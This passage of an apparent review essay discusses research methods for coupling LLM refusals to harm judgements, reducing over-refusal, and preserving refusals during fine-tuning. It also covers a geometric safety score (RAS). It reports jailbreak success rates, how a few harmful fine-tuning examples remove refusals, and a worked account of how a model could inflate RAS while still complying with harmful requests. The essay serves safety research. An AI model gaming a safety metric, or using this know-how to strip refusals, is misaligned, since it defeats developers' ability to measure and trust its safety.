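The ordinary fine-tuning row is a partial control. It uses the same prompts and refusals as HARC but leaves out both the coupling losses and the term that protects benign responses. That term could explain much of the difference in over-refusal. It is less likely to explain the difference in attack success, because keeping benign responses unchanged should not by itself stop attacks, so the coupling losses probably add robustness.

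It is less clear whether the losses stop attacks by shrinking the angle between the two directions. They also strengthen the refusal signal on harmful prompts, which could stop attacks even if the directions stayed perpendicular. Training several models with different coupling weights would show whether attack success falls as the angle shrinks. Applying the losses to two unrelated directions would be a further control.

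CodeAttack was still the hardest attack to stop after training, succeeding 29% of the time on Llama and 34% on Qwen. Chua and colleagues suggest that the activations it produces are nearly perpendicular to both directions, so the coupling losses have almost no gradient there. But the gradient of a cosine with respect to the activation $h$ has length $\sin\theta/\lVert h\rVert$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and the direction, so for a given $\lVert h\rVert$ it is largest at a right angle. A likelier explanation is that the training set contained few prompts like CodeAttack's, so the losses rarely acted on such activations.

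Someone with access to the weights could undo HARC's robustness by training on about 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed with knowledge of the coupling. If coupling makes harmfulness and refusal share a direction, an attack that suppresses refusal may also lower the score of a separate detector that relies on harmfulness.

### Making answers depend on the harm judgement

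Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VA*, link the two decisions by editing weights directly, without gradient training. In each attention or MLP component, they train one linear classifier to separate benign from harmful prompts and another to separate answered from refused ones. The classifiers give two unit directions, $v_b$ for "benign" and $v_a$ for "answer". If a selected component multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$ to produce its output, the edited matrix is

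$$W' = W + (c\,Wv_b - Wv_a)\,v_a^\top$$

where $c$ is the ratio of the spread along $v_a$ to the spread along $v_b$. Multiplying out gives $xW'v_a = c\,xWv_b$, so the "answer" readout becomes a scaled copy of the old "benign" readout. Suppose $c$ is 0.5 and a harmful prompt has an "answer" readout of 2 and a "benign" readout of −3. The edit changes the "answer" readout to −1.5, which favours refusal. If the model wrongly judged the prompt to be benign, the edit would make it more willing to answer. Because each edit affects later layers, Zhang and colleagues repeat the process up to 30 times and keep the version that does best on validation prompts.

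The paper reports that the two directions start nearly perpendicular in all 12 models tested, and concludes that the models treat the decisions as independent. It argues that high-dimensional geometry cannot explain the angle, because both directions classify prompts accurately. But accurate classifiers can still have noisy directions, especially when the analysis uses only 128 prompts of each kind, as it does here.

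The choice of prompts may also have widened the angle. If a model answered every benign prompt and refused every harmful one, the two classifiers would have identical labels and the angle would be zero. The benign prompts came from a collection built to provoke over-refusal, and the harmful ones from a set used to test for jailbreaks, so whether the model answers probably matches whether the prompt is harmless less often than in ordinary traffic.

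The 12 models had roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters. LLM-VA's F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, was 11.45% higher than that of AlphaSteer, the best steering baseline. The edited models kept 95.92% of their performance on other tasks. However, Zhang and colleagues chose evaluation prompts that the original models had handled wrongly. This choice favours methods that change behaviour and may miss new errors on prompts the models used to handle well.

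LLM-VA does not train on refusals, so refusal training cannot explain its gains, but it does use labelled prompts to choose its edits. A control could copy a different readout into the "answer" direction, such as one that separates prompts by topic, using edits of the same size and the same number of attempts. If only the "benign" readout reduced both jailbreaks and over-refusal, that would be good evidence that the link between "benign" and "answer" matters.

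### Projecting gradients instead of activations

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) applies projection to gradients, not activations. A gradient has one number for each trainable weight and describes how a training example would change those weights. Gradients therefore lie in a different space from activations, with millions of dimensions instead of thousands. A right angle between two gradients does not imply a right angle between any two activation directions.

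Their method, GOAL, trains on harmful prompts with refusals, ordinary prompts with answers, and harmless prompts that sound harmful, also with answers. Before training, it computes the gradients of 200 harmful examples and finds the ten directions that hold most of their energy. With these as the columns of $V$, it removes the matching part of each gradient $g$ from the harmless look-alikes:

$$\tilde g = g - VV^\top g$$

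The method removes part of the gradient from look-alike prompts and leaves gradients from harmful and ordinary prompts unchanged. Although the look-alike gradient trains the model to answer, a small step along the removed part would have raised the log-probability of a refusal more than that of the correct answer for 70% to 76% of held-out look-alikes.

GOAL also has a contrastive loss, which acts on activations. At the last layer, it pulls harmful prompts towards one another and pushes them away from harmless look-alikes. Chen and colleagues tested the two parts separately and included ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 examples, with the same layers and settings. The table gives the share of harmless look-alikes that each model answered, averaged over five test sets:

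| Training | Gemma-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 61.9% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| With gradient projection | 82.8% | 87.4% | 86.8% |
| With contrastive loss | 80.6% | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| With both | 85.7% | 90.9% | 89.7% |

This is the cleanest control among these methods. In the Llama models, most of the improvement came from training on the right examples, and projection alone added only 2 to 3 percentage points. In Gemma, projection added more than ordinary fine-tuning did. Safety scores on JailbreakBench stayed between 95% and 97% for all the trained versions. Human judges also reviewed Llama-2-7B's responses to 200 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They found that the model wrongly refused 21.5% of them after ordinary fine-tuning and 10% after full GOAL, and that more of its answers were useful with full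 GOAL.

The benefit can be attributed to harmful gradients in particular only if projecting against them works better than projecting against benign or random subspaces of equal rank. The random subspace is a weak comparison because ten random directions among millions contain almost none of a gradient's squared length, so removing the gradient's components along them is nearly the same as ordinary fine-tuning. A subspace built from benign gradients is a stricter test because projecting against it can remove a substantial part of the update.

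Chen and colleagues also tested two alternatives in Llama-2-7B. Removing only the average harmful gradient, a single direction, gave 86.2%, compared with 87.4% for ten directions. PCGrad, a general method for resolving conflicts between training objectives, gave 85.2%, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. The ten-dimensional subspace therefore seems to help, though the differences are small.

The harmful gradients are concentrated in this subspace partly because refusals are worded repetitively. The subspace's ten directions held 78% of the energy of those gradients. When Chen and colleagues paired the same refusals with benign prompts, the leading ten directions of the resulting gradients held 57% of their energy, compared with 29% when the benign prompts had helpful answers.

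### Preserving the refusal subspace during fine-tuning

Training can also weaken refusals by accident, when a developer adapts a safe model to a new task. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, try to prevent this by protecting the refusal subspace. They freeze the model's weights and train small modules that edit its activations, a technique called representation fine-tuning, or ReFT. A penalty discourages edits inside the refusal subspace of the original model:

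$$L_{\text{geom}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert B_0B_0^\top(\tilde h - h)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the edited activation and the columns of $B_0$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the refusal subspace. Edits outside the subspace incur no penalty.

Asif and Amiri measured how far fine-tuning moves the refusal subspace with

$$\text{Drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\theta_i$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the original $k$-dimensional subspace and one extracted after training. In Llama-3.1-8B, training on only ten harmful examples increased the drift, weakened the activations' component in the original subspace and raised attack success. These changes happened together, so they do not establish that drift caused the loss of safety.

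Llama, Gemma and Qwen models fine-tuned on new tasks with the penalty had attack success rates similar to those of the original safe models and remained competitive on the tasks. The right control is ReFT without the penalty, since it has the same frozen weights and the same kind of edits. In the test with ten harmful examples, models trained with plain ReFT rapidly lost their refusals, so freezing the weights is not enough to protect refusals. Models trained with LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weights, also lost their refusals rapidly.

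A second control would apply the penalty to a different subspace that contains a similar share of the edits, to test whether the benefit comes simply from making the edits smaller. The penalty may also miss edits outside the refusal subspace that still affect refusal, because later layers can mix perpendicular directions. RefusalGuard is designed to preserve the original model's refusals, so it will probably preserve that model's over-refusals too.

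### Scoring checkpoints by refusal alignment

If fine-tuning weakens refusal in a measurable way, a geometric score could warn developers before they run expensive safety tests. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, propose the Refusal Alignment Score. They take a difference-in-means direction $\hat r_l$ at each layer $l$ of a safe reference model and keep it fixed. For a related model, they measure the average cosine between $\hat r_l$ and the activations of harmful prompts, half of the weight going to direct requests and half to jailbreaks. The score depends on how far this average falls below the reference model's:

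$$\mathrm{RAS} = \frac{100}{1+\exp\big(5(d-0.75)\big)}$$

Here $d$ is the drop after calibration on other models from the same family with known attack success rates. A drop of zero gives 97.7 and a drop of one gives 22.3. Every reference model gets 97.7, regardless of how safe it is.

Huang and colleagues tested the score on 18 models held out from calibration, six each from the Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B families. They compared the score with the share of harmful requests each model did not comply with. The Pearson correlation was 0.934, and the rank correlation was 0.851. The score ordered 127 of the 153 possible pairs of models correctly, or 83%.

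RAS therefore predicts broad differences between held-out models fairly well but is less reliable for close comparisons. In Gemma, the Pearson correlation was 0.994 but the rank correlation was 0.771, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 1. This pattern can arise when a score separates very safe models from very unsafe ones but does not order similar models well. The behavioural test used direct requests from HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions, so the correlations do not measure how well RAS predicts resistance to jailbreaks.

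Some models did not fit the pattern. One "uncensored" Llama model still had a positive alignment of 0.064 on direct harmful requests, but it complied with 94% of the HEx-PHI requests. Huang and colleagues do not assume that their direction isolates refusal from recognition of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to comply barely changes its harmfulness judgement, so if the direction partly measures recognition, a model could keep some alignment after losing its refusals. A Gemma model trained on reasoning showed the opposite mismatch, with lower alignment than the reference model but only 8% compliance, compared with 23% for the reference. Fine-tuning might have rotated its refusal direction away from the fixed one without weakening refusal.

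The main attraction of RAS is its speed. On five models, it was 3 to 80 times faster than generating and judging responses, not counting the time needed to run behavioural tests for calibration and choose layers by hand.

Training a model to raise its RAS could make the score much less informative. Suppose a model no longer refuses harmful requests, and its activations on harmful prompts have length 10 and a cosine of zero with $\hat r_l$. Adding $3\hat r_l$ to every activation would raise the cosine to $3/\sqrt{109}$, or 0.29, which is about the alignment of the Llama reference model. If the layers after the scored ones learned to subtract the same vector, the model would still comply with every harmful request. A model that refused everything could also score well, because harmless prompts are not used to score a new model.

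It seems that no one has tested whether training would find such a shortcut. HARC is the closest case, because it directly raises the cosine between harmful activations and a refusal direction. It probably also raises RAS, and it makes models safer on average, but CodeAttack still succeeded about a third of the time. HARC also trains explicit refusals and penalises the same signal on benign prompts, which makes the simple shortcut harder to use.

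Choosing the checkpoint with the highest RAS creates a milder form of the same pressure, because it favours models whose scores overstate their safety. Developers can limit the problem by not using the score in the training loss or to choose the final checkpoint. They can also extract a new refusal direction from each trained model and test whether removing it still changes refusals. If the score rises but removing the direction no longer changes refusals, training has probably changed the measurement without strengthening refusal.
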